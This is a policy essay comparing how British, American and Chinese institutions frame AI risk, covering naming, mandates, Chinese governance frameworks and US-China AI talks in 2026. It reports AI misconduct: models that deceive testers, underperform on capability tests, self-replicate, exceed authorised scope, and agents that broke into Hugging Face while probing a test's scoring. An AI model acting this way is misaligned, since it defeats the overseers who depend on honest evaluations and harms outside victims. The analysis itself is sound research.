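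The report's results are less clear-cut than Lutnick's summary that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The claim that DeepSeek costs more rests on a comparison with one American model. NIST announced the 12-fold difference in hijacking without giving the two rates, so readers cannot tell whether the American models were nearly immune or merely better. GPT-5 and Opus 4 run only on servers that their developers or partners control, where the company can filter requests and answers, while anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without such filters. That difference may explain part of the gap in jailbreaking, although DeepSeek's users face the risk whatever the cause.

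Asia Society's analysts called American assessments of Chinese models "sometimes politicized" and thought that CAISI's connection with them made it an awkward partner in formal diplomacy. The British have also tested Chinese models, as Kyle instructed, but they describe the results differently. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, when CAISI ran its comparison. Stating the gap in months lets readers decide whether the Chinese models are far behind, and lets testers check whether the gap is shrinking.

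The two bodies still work together. That same month they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

### The 2026 executive order and misalignment in Washington

CAISI's standing within the government became less secure in 2026. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations, according to Asia Society. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the next month, so the pause either ended quickly or did not cover this kind of work.

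An executive order that Trump had issued that month caused the pause. It set up a classified test of new models' cyber abilities, which the national security agencies lead with CAISI's help. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages its developer to hand it over for up to 30 days of testing before release. Developers may refuse. The threshold is secret because publishing it could reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace.

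Asia Society's analysts read the order as the first American framework to judge advanced models by their national security capabilities rather than by general concerns about safety. They warned that cyber agencies might build a process too narrow to cover dangers such as autonomous behaviour and loss of control. In their view, CAISI has the expertise but not the authority, and the order gives it a supporting role.

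CAISI does not appear to have published anything on misalignment comparable to the British studies. Its hijacking tests come closest, since a hijacked agent pursues a goal its user never chose. But an attacker supplies that goal, so hijacking is a security problem in the strict sense. The other work in NIST's recent announcements concerns measurement methods and an initiative to make AI agents secure, compatible with one another and trusted enough for wide use.

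This silence is weak evidence of what CAISI does, because some of its testing is classified and it can publish only what its superiors allow. It is also unclear whether the renaming ended any American work on misalignment, because there may not have been much. Raimondo's 2024 strategy had not mentioned loss of control, and that year's joint tests mainly measured what models could do. The American institute was about 18 months old when Lutnick changed its name and had only begun to publish. Carvao's claim that the change marked a pivot is right about the institute's public work, which had included guidance for developers and now also includes ranking American models against Chinese ones.

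### What a name may change later

The renaming could still change the work slowly, even if current projects continue. A grant made in 2026 may reflect decisions from before the renaming, and researchers hired by a safety institute do not all leave when it becomes a security institute. But the next applicants will have read the new name, the next finance minister will fund the work it suggests, and foreign governments will use it to decide whether to share anything. If that happens, a comparison after 20 months is too early to show the effect.

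So far, the British evidence on hiring and funding goes against this. The institute advertised for alignment researchers under the new name and ended up with a larger technical staff, and the main grants for alignment came after the change. The word "security" may have helped, because an institute with that word in its name fits easily beside the prime minister's other advisers and is harder to dismiss as partisan, as American conservatives had dismissed "AI safety". Nobody can show that the new name helped, because there is no British institute with the old name to compare it with.

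Canada and Australia kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, and Germany chose both "safety" and "security" for its new body. The Canadian and Australian institutes contribute to the same Alignment Project as the British security institute, which would be unlikely if an institute's name decided what it studied. But the three governments are close allies with similar concerns, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that the names make no difference.

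Access is harder to judge. Britain's closest partners before the renaming were the United States, Canada and France, and it has since added agreements with Australia and Germany. The group of partners has not obviously narrowed, though Kyle had limited the sharing of test results to allies. If the institute's other grants turn out not to include alignment, the cancellation of the Alignment Project's second round would be the first sign of a change in funding.

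In the United States the objection has more force, but the name is hard to separate from the mandate that came with it. A researcher who wants to study misalignment would probably mind the new name less than the absence of misalignment from CAISI's list of tasks. Burns lost his post over a former employer, and would have lost it whatever the institute was called. The administration's plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House could also affect its work more than the renaming.

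## Where misalignment falls in each vocabulary

Misalignment is missing from CAISI's list of tasks and from the 31 risks that Chinese companies test their chatbots for. Officials can easily overlook it because it fits neither of the usual pictures of harm. The harm comes from the system's own behaviour, so a security engineer may find no attacker to keep out. Misalignment is a safety problem if safety and security are distinguished by the direction of harm.

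But misalignment can make the failure rates that safety engineers depend on unreliable. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it, and its good record is then no better evidence than that of a saboteur who knows the inspection schedule. The harm comes from the system, as safety engineers expect, but the system can behave like the adversaries that security engineers plan for.

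Security engineers can deal with some misalignment without deciding whether a machine can be hostile. The definition of security covers unauthorised action as well as hostile action, and in computing, permissions determine what is unauthorised. A program that opens a payroll file without permission has breached security, whether a thief or a careless programmer wrote it. A misaligned system that goes beyond what its operators allow is a security problem in the same sense, but one that stays within its permissions is not. The customer-service model that hangs up on difficult callers has permission to end calls, and a model that misleads its testers has permission to answer their questions.

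### Loss of control in the British and American mandates

In Munich, Kyle put loss of control under "security" but did not explain why. He may have been thinking about who needs protection. If an AI system that nobody can stop could endanger the country, it is a matter of national security, as a pandemic is, even though a virus has no intentions.

UK AISI's control team treats the model itself as a possible adversary, much as companies guard against dishonest employees by limiting each person's access and having someone else check the work. Security engineers call this kind of danger an insider threat. The approach suits misalignment because people who plan for an opponent will be less surprised by a model that behaves well only when observed.

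Kyle's idea covers only severe cases, since a rude customer-service model would not count as a threat to Britain. The control team's idea helps to contain a misaligned system but does not explain why it has the wrong goals or how to give it better ones. UK AISI has an alignment team to study those questions, so its research covers more than the word "security" alone would justify. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has proposed a finer scale with three levels (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control), partly to help governments prepare for threats to national security. A scale like this could let British officials discuss smaller failures too.

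Lutnick's mandate for CAISI omits loss of control and mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in reference to adversaries' systems. Its wording doesn't cover an American model that developed such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

CAISI's staff could still justify studying deception as a measurement problem, without using the word misalignment. They have to measure what models can do, and their measurements are wrong if a model hides its abilities. The June 2026 executive order makes this more pressing, because a model that deliberately did badly on the classified cyber test might stay below the threshold for further testing.

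American officials have used broader language with China than CAISI's mandate does. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### The Chinese framework of 2024

By September 2024, an official Chinese list of AI risks included loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts 26 risks into 13 inherent risks, which come from AI's models, data and systems, and 13 application risks, which come from its use. Loss of control is the last of the 26. It is listed among the ethical risks of application, after discrimination and after changes in attitudes to employment, fertility and education that might unsettle the "traditional social order". The framework describes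 it as the risk that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people.

The drafters classed an AI system's bid for power as an application risk, which is strange because one would expect such a risk to arise from something a user does. A system that seeks power for itself has a fault of its own, which sounds more like an inherent risk. The drafters' list of inherent risks instead includes disruption of the supply chain by "certain countries" that restrict exports, an obvious reference to American controls on chips.

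The drafters matched every risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is to put efficient emergency controls on systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety. These controls would help a power company whose AI had gone wrong, but they would not cover a model that a developer was still testing. The drafters also asked developers for "alignment algorithms", but in an item about bias. They wanted research on explaining AI's decisions as well, to prevent "malicious consequences resulting from unintended decisions". This may be the closest they came to misalignment, though the phrase is odd, since an unintended decision has no malice behind it.

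The official English version calls all 26 items "safety risks", including loss of control, and uses "security" for the nation, ideology, computing infrastructure and the supply chain. But the table at the end lists the same 26 items under the heading "AI Safety and Security Risks". The drafters did not have to choose between the two words, because the Chinese title has only anquan. An English reader who compared the translation with Kyle's speech might still conclude that the Chinese consider loss of control a safety problem and the British consider it a security problem.

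### The 2025 version and the word *shikong*

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released Version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the document is not binding. They expect technical standards to follow from it, as standards for labelling AI-generated content followed the first version.

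The drafters added a third group, derivative risks. It covers wider effects on society such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, describes the passage on AI escaping human control as part of this group. The drafters now wrote that a sudden leap in intelligence might cause this loss of control. The new grouping still treats loss of control as a side effect of widespread use, although a developer could lose control of a model that nobody outside the company had ever used.

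The subject is much more prominent elsewhere in Version 2.0, which adds a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI in which human control comes first. Under that principle, people should keep the final decision at critical stages and be able to stop a system in extreme situations with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the discussion of extreme risks was one of the most important changes.

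Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory went further, Jiang reports, writing in a commentary for the regulator's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He also described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An English writer would probably need both "safety" and "security" to cover that list, but in Chinese all of it is anquan.

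These measures work best when the fault is visible, because an operator has to notice a problem before pressing a stop button. A model that deceives its testers gives them no reason to press it. The drafters partly addressed this by asking developers to test regularly for a potential loss of control. They also introduced five grades of risk, based on the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and its scale of use. An unreleased model has hardly any users, so only its intelligence would push it toward a high grade.

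The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is ambiguous. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, the military law specialist Li Qiang found no established definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI. The English text of Version 2.0 uses "loss of control" in two headings that differ in Chinese. The heading on systems that compete with people for power refers to AI "breaking away from human control" (脱离人类控制), while the heading on weapons knowledge reaching terrorists uses *shikong*. The Chinese text also uses *shikong* for dangers to human survival, so the word covers both subjects.

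Li proposed calling an AI system out of control if it does not run according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition is close to misalignment, and the second is what most English-speaking researchers mean by loss of control. Under this definition, the customer-service model is already out of control, although its owner can switch it off at any time. A Chinese expert using Li's definition could therefore report many cases of *shikong* in the same systems where a British expert would report no loss of control.

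Both versions of the framework also tie loss of control to self-awareness, which may make the risk sound more remote than it is. Western researchers generally do not think a system needs to be conscious to resist its operators, and the Chinese word may not refer to consciousness either. A 2021 paper co-authored by Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of risk. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that "consciousness" in the paper sometimes covers what English-speaking researchers call scheming and situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. If the framework's drafters used "self-awareness" in a similar way, their view was closer to that of Western researchers than the translation suggests.

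### Version 3.0 and the statements of 2026

TC260 released Version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to Xinhua's report, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), the drafters updated the risks but kept the method of classifying them and matching them with technical and administrative measures. The state radio broadcaster's report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), quotes an official of the regulator's data centre on gaps in testing. He named contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. These are mostly security problems in the engineering sense, and none of the three experts in that report mentioned loss of control.

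A Korean commentator described a more ambitious document in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (roughly, "China's chilling warning about AI risks"). By this account, the document covers real cases of models that deceived evaluators or refused to shut down, and includes an appendix on AI agents. Under the appendix, every agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and its operators should cancel its credentials when they retire it. The commentator compares these rules to the way an organisation hires, supervises and dismisses staff. They also resemble UK AISI's approach to control. Chinese cybersecurity officials and British alignment researchers probably reached this approach separately, since limiting permissions is old advice in computer security.

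The commentator concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while the Chinese fear it escaping the order of state and society. Much in the framework supports the claim about the Chinese, including its items on ideology and "cognitive warfare". But the contrast is too simple, because the commentator also says the Chinese drafters included the dangers Americans fear.

Chinese leaders also spoke about loss of control in 2026. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, was collecting encouraging statements, so its list is weak evidence of how often Chinese leaders raise the subject. In September Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported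 that the AI regulator had flagged the risk. On 15 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", where "secondary" probably translates the same Chinese term as "derivative".

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six risks of AI in a magazine article, and loss of control was not among them. According to HK01's Hong Kong news report *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first is to political security, which he thought hostile forces could damage with deepfakes and rumours. The others are cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that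 a large state-affiliated think tank did consider loss of control in a report on AI safety, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

But the security establishment does not have a single view. Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at a leading national security think tank, named loss of control over advanced AI as one of two dangers to the world, the other being that great powers might misjudge each other. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported her remarks in 2025, along with an experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory that tested for loss of control. The researchers put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in computing resources. More than half showed a tendency to replicate without control. Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist,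 had warned that summer that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both the experiment and the warning concern what a system does by itself, without an attacker.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told them to do so. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

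The second case has no outside victim. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exceeding an authorised scope does not necessarily involve deception, and security engineers can recognise that kind of fault. The harder case is a model that stays within its permissions but recognises a test and hides how it would otherwise behave.

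| Vocabulary | Agents break into Hugging Face | A model deceives its testers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, as engineers use it | A failure of OpenAI's system, which harmed others | A failure of the system and of the evidence for its safety |
| Security, as engineers use it | Unauthorised access, whatever the motive | Outside the term unless the model exceeds its permissions |
| "Security" in Kyle's usage | A cyberattack and a risk from the models themselves | Included if it could lead to loss of control |
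| "Security" in CAISI's mandate | A demonstrable cyber risk | Named only for adversaries' systems |
| Anquan in Chinese frameworks | Cybersecurity and the control of agents | Loss of control in the principles, but no category in the rules for incidents |

Security language works well for the Hugging Face case, since the company could close the way in and check what the intruders had reached without knowing why they came. But an investigator who stopped there would miss what OpenAI most needed to know, which was why the agents broke in. Better barriers would not change what the agents were trying to do, and a company that fixed only its barriers would have to rely on them again with its next model. In the hacked car example, an attack caused a safety failure, whereas here a safety failure at OpenAI caused a security breach at Hugging Face.

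In a glossary entry, Li suggests applying two tests of control from international law to AI systems by analogy. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as paying, training or equipping it. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. OpenAI had built, trained and equipped its agents and had organised the test, so it had something like overall control. It did not have effective control of the attack, because it had not ordered one.

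A foreign government might find it hard to believe that an intrusion by a misaligned AI system was unintended. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagined agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. If officials see every intrusion as hostile, security language could lead them to mistake a misaligned system's behavior for an act of state.

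The word anquan easily covers the Hugging Face case, but Chinese procedures fit it less well. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines for emergencies involving AI that list three types of incident: harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. The examples of cyberattacks are attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or overwhelming a service, not attacks by them. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not mention loss of control. A company whose agents had attacked someone else would probably report a cyberattack, but none of the three types would prompt it to report why the agents had done so. The agent rules in Version 3.0 would suit the case better, since they concern what an agent may do and who must approve it.

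"Safety" is the best word for the model that deceives its testers, because a safety engineer has to ask whether the evidence supports the claim that a system is safe, and here it does not. The ordinary sense of "security" tends to leave the case out, since nobody has broken in and nothing is missing. Kyle's broader usage can include it, but only if a British official argues that the deception might lead to a catastrophe. UK AISI's researchers do test for this kind of deception. American officials have less reason to look for it, because CAISI's mandate directs their attention to "demonstrable risks" and testers cannot demonstrate a risk that a model has successfully hidden from them.

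The Chinese usage covers deceptive models in principle, and Version 3.0 may include one as an example. The working documents cover them less well. Under the emergency guidelines, officials judge severity by the importance of the services and data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. A model that misled its testers in a laboratory would score close to zero on all three. The chatbot standard has a similar weakness, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised the test questions would pass.

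## Whether security language helps or hinders talks with China

American and Chinese officials resumed formal talks about the dangers of AI in 2026, after a gap of more than two years. They had no common word for the dangers and, by September, none for the technology either. Some people who follow the talks think "security" is a bad basis for them, because officials who use the word tend to treat the other country as the threat and keep test results secret. Others think that presidents will act on AI only if they see it as a matter of security. Still others think the words matter little compared with mistrust, export controls and the lack of an obvious contact on either side.

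### What security language might do

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, that "AI security" should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talented people. Concordia AI's newsletter summarised her argument in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She argued that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. She wants the talks to cover a few serious subjects, among them cyberattacks, loss of control and the use of AI in nuclear command.

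Once officials class a subject as national security, secrecy becomes normal and a rival's progress starts to look like a loss. The American order of June 2026, for example, includes a secret threshold for advanced models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives other examples in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao reports that American officials restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds and considered security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

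Few people argue openly that the word "security" helps, but several make arguments that depend on it. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, warned in an essay on the eve of Trump's visit that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in nuclear, biological, financial and other fields, and that only China and the United States could lead a response. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, wanted to build on Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He proposed bringing in other nuclear powers and adding detailed rules for assessing risk.

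Bessent used similar reasoning when he said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Each government can protect itself from terrorists by working with the other, which is less true of most issues they argue about. This reasoning also suits the Trump administration, whose vice president told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Asia Society's analysts thought that because the June order treated some models as strategic technologies, it could eventually inform talks with China about reducing risk.

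Xiao mainly blames factors other than language. Experts from both countries already discuss many of these dangers in unofficial meetings, and she calls the main obstacles "less technical than political". She would like both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue and to protect participating scientists from later trouble with travel or exchanges. She also asks them to stop describing every development in AI as strategic rivalry, so she does think language has some effect.

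Cai's own centre at Fudan University points to American pressure for tighter chip controls and to a White House memorandum on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The memorandum accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is sceptical for a different reason. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he argues that what each government does at home will matter more, at least for now, than anything they agree on. If he is right, the wording of a joint statement can do only limited harm or good.

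### From Geneva to Washington

The previous official dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described the subject as "artificial intelligence (AI) risk and safety". The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came six months later, and by June 2026 it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments, according to the Asia Society. Talks described as being about "safety" had thus led to an agreement about nuclear weapons, which are plainly a security matter.

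Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention safety or security. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

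Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. During that time, Xiao complained that Beijing had published no agenda of its own and was leaving the Americans to shape the discussion. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent's security argument may have helped get the dialogue onto the presidents' list, but it did not make either side hurry.

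The setting of the talks probably mattered more than their vocabulary. Bessent leads for the Americans because he already runs the trade negotiations, and the first exchange took place within them. This gives AI a regular place on the agenda of senior officials. A quarrel over tariffs could also disrupt the dialogue, since the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

### One dialogue with two names

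Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

| | White House | Chinese State Council, in English |
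|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the passages are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. Neither contains "safety" or "security". Journalists added such words themselves, as in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

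The American name, "super intelligence", comes from Trump, who disliked the term "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. But the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which probably means that China does not intend to adopt the term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

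The governments therefore set up a dialogue and an incident channel without agreeing on what to call the technology, or on whether they had agreed. This suggests that they don't need a common glossary before they start talks. Each could use the term that suited its own officials and public.

It is much weaker evidence about "safety" and "security". SI and AI are, for now, two names for the same technologies, so an official can replace one with the other without changing the agenda. But "safety", "security" and anquan cover different sets of harms. Replacing "safety" with anquan might add political speech to the agenda, and replacing it with "security" in the engineers' sense might remove misalignment from it. The September drafters avoided this problem by writing "risks", which doesn't commit anyone to a list of harms. Announcing a dialogue is also easy, and a disagreement about terms might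 appear only when officials have to decide what to report or test.

The word most likely to cause trouble is "incident", which both texts use but neither passage defines. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the channel.

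If Chinese officials followed their own 2025 emergency guidelines, they might call about a chatbot's political answers, which would probably surprise the Americans. They might also see no reason to call about a model that had deceived its testers. Nothing suggests that Beijing intends to apply the guidelines to the channel, but without an agreed definition each side will tend to use its own.

The name SI could also become a problem later. Trump gave officials until about late November to develop a possible new definition. If they moved toward the researchers' older and much narrower meaning, Washington would have few or no "SI incidents" to report, while Beijing would still expect calls about ordinary AI.

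VOA, the American government's broadcaster, has already used both meanings in one report on the Shenzhen meeting. It used SI for AI in general, and it quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the difficulty of controlling a "superintelligence" a thousand times smarter than people. A reader who applied the official definition to Wang's essay would think he was worried about today's chatbots.

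### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

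The warning about secrecy is most relevant to testing. Bessent offered to exchange practices but not results, and even practices may be hard to share when they concern the classified cyber test. Asia Society adds that cyberattacks are an especially sensitive subject with China, because Americans accuse Chinese hackers of targeting US critical infrastructure.

But the secrecy is older than the new names. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024, when the American institute still had "safety" in its name. Those tests were secret because of their subject. Even so, the agency and Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. Officials might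 one day share such a safeguard with China without revealing the test behind it, though sharing it with American companies would be much easier.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Xiao had asked governments not to take this kind of step before a dialogue, but the meeting went ahead. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI and drug control. They announced no major breakthrough.

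Washington's chip controls also predate the change of vocabulary, although Cai could reply that Washington justifies them as national security, the use of the word she objects to. TC260 was already complaining in September 2024 about countries that disrupt the supply chain. Asia Society's analysts also say that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers at any international meeting, including Bletchley. This suggests that the reluctance to engage owes more to rivalry than to the word "security", which has mostly given officials another way to express it.

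The two governments reported the Shenzhen talks differently. Xi told Trump that the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "Security risks" probably translates 安全风险 (*anquan fengxian*), which could just as correctly be translated as "safety risks", the phrase in TC260's English text of 2024. An American who read only Xinhua's English might think that Xi was worried about hackers and had mentioned human control as a separate subject.

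Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase could leave out a small strike. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

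Xi's account of human control covered AI in general, while Bessent's covered armed force. They may have been describing the same conversation, or two parts of it. The difference is a better test of whether wording matters than the two names in September, because it affects what each government has promised. Only Xi's version would cover a model that escaped from a laboratory.

Trump used a third vocabulary. On 20 November he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for a technology that might be "too super", but gave no details of their content or timing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a new position for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. He used SI on both occasions, so the word cannot explain why he changed his mind. More likely causes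 include the incidents with escaped AI agents and a series of technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director.

In the same interview about military decisions, Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Cai would recognise the problem, but Bessent saw no conflict between describing China's AI as a threat and praising an agreement with China. Evidence from 2026 indicates that security language makes it harder to share models, chips and test results but does not prevent leaders from agreeing on things they both fear. It may even have helped them agree on the subjects they chose, such as weapons and terrorism.

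It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 25 November that an agriculture group had met in Beijing over the previous two days, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Neither government appears to have made a similar announcement about AI by then. Officials may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the November round, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the experts who test models have still not exchanged anything. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

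### Who should talk to whom

Disagreement over who should attend the talks goes back to the Geneva meeting. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. Asia Society's analysts think that generalists staffed both sides. The Chinese delegation did include the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries for science and for industry, according to the White House's list, but the foreign ministry led it.

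Sheehan has suggested which Chinese bodies suit which subjects, and Asia Society's analysts discuss the American bodies. Together, their suggestions give a rough pairing of Chinese and American bodies.

| Subject | Likely Chinese body | Likely American body | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of advanced models | Cyberspace Administration of China, with TC260 | CAISI | The Chinese regulator has mostly tested for political content, and CAISI has no say over releases |
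| Nuclear, chemical and biological misuse | None obvious | Department of Energy | Much of the American testing is secret |
| AI policy in general | National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planner | Treasury | Neither specialises in testing models |
| Direction of the science | Ministry of Science and Technology | White House science office | The American office seems to have done little on governing advanced models |
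| Arms control | Foreign ministry's arms control department | State Department's arms control bureau | Private companies own the models and have commercial interests in them |

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can test a model are usually not the people with power over it. CAISI has the most expertise in the American government. The China AI Safety and Development Association sounds like its equivalent but does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

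The association is the best example of a name that did affect relations between the countries. Sheehan writes that in 2024 Chinese officials did not want to be left out of the new international network of AI safety institutes. Foreign contacts told them that they would need a safety institute of their own even to be considered for an invitation. Several parts of the government competed to run it, and the compromise was an association of existing bodies. By the time the association appeared in Paris, the network had already held its first meeting. Within days Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and the United States later did the same.

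For talks on misalignment, the most useful participants would be CAISI on the American side and the Cyberspace Administration and TC260 on the Chinese side. The Cyberspace Administration already runs mandatory tests, and Sheehan says that over the past two years it has started to look beyond political content to cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. TC260 has a new working group on AI anquan, which he translates as "AI Safety/Security". He expects the group to become important in how the Chinese state deals with advanced AI.

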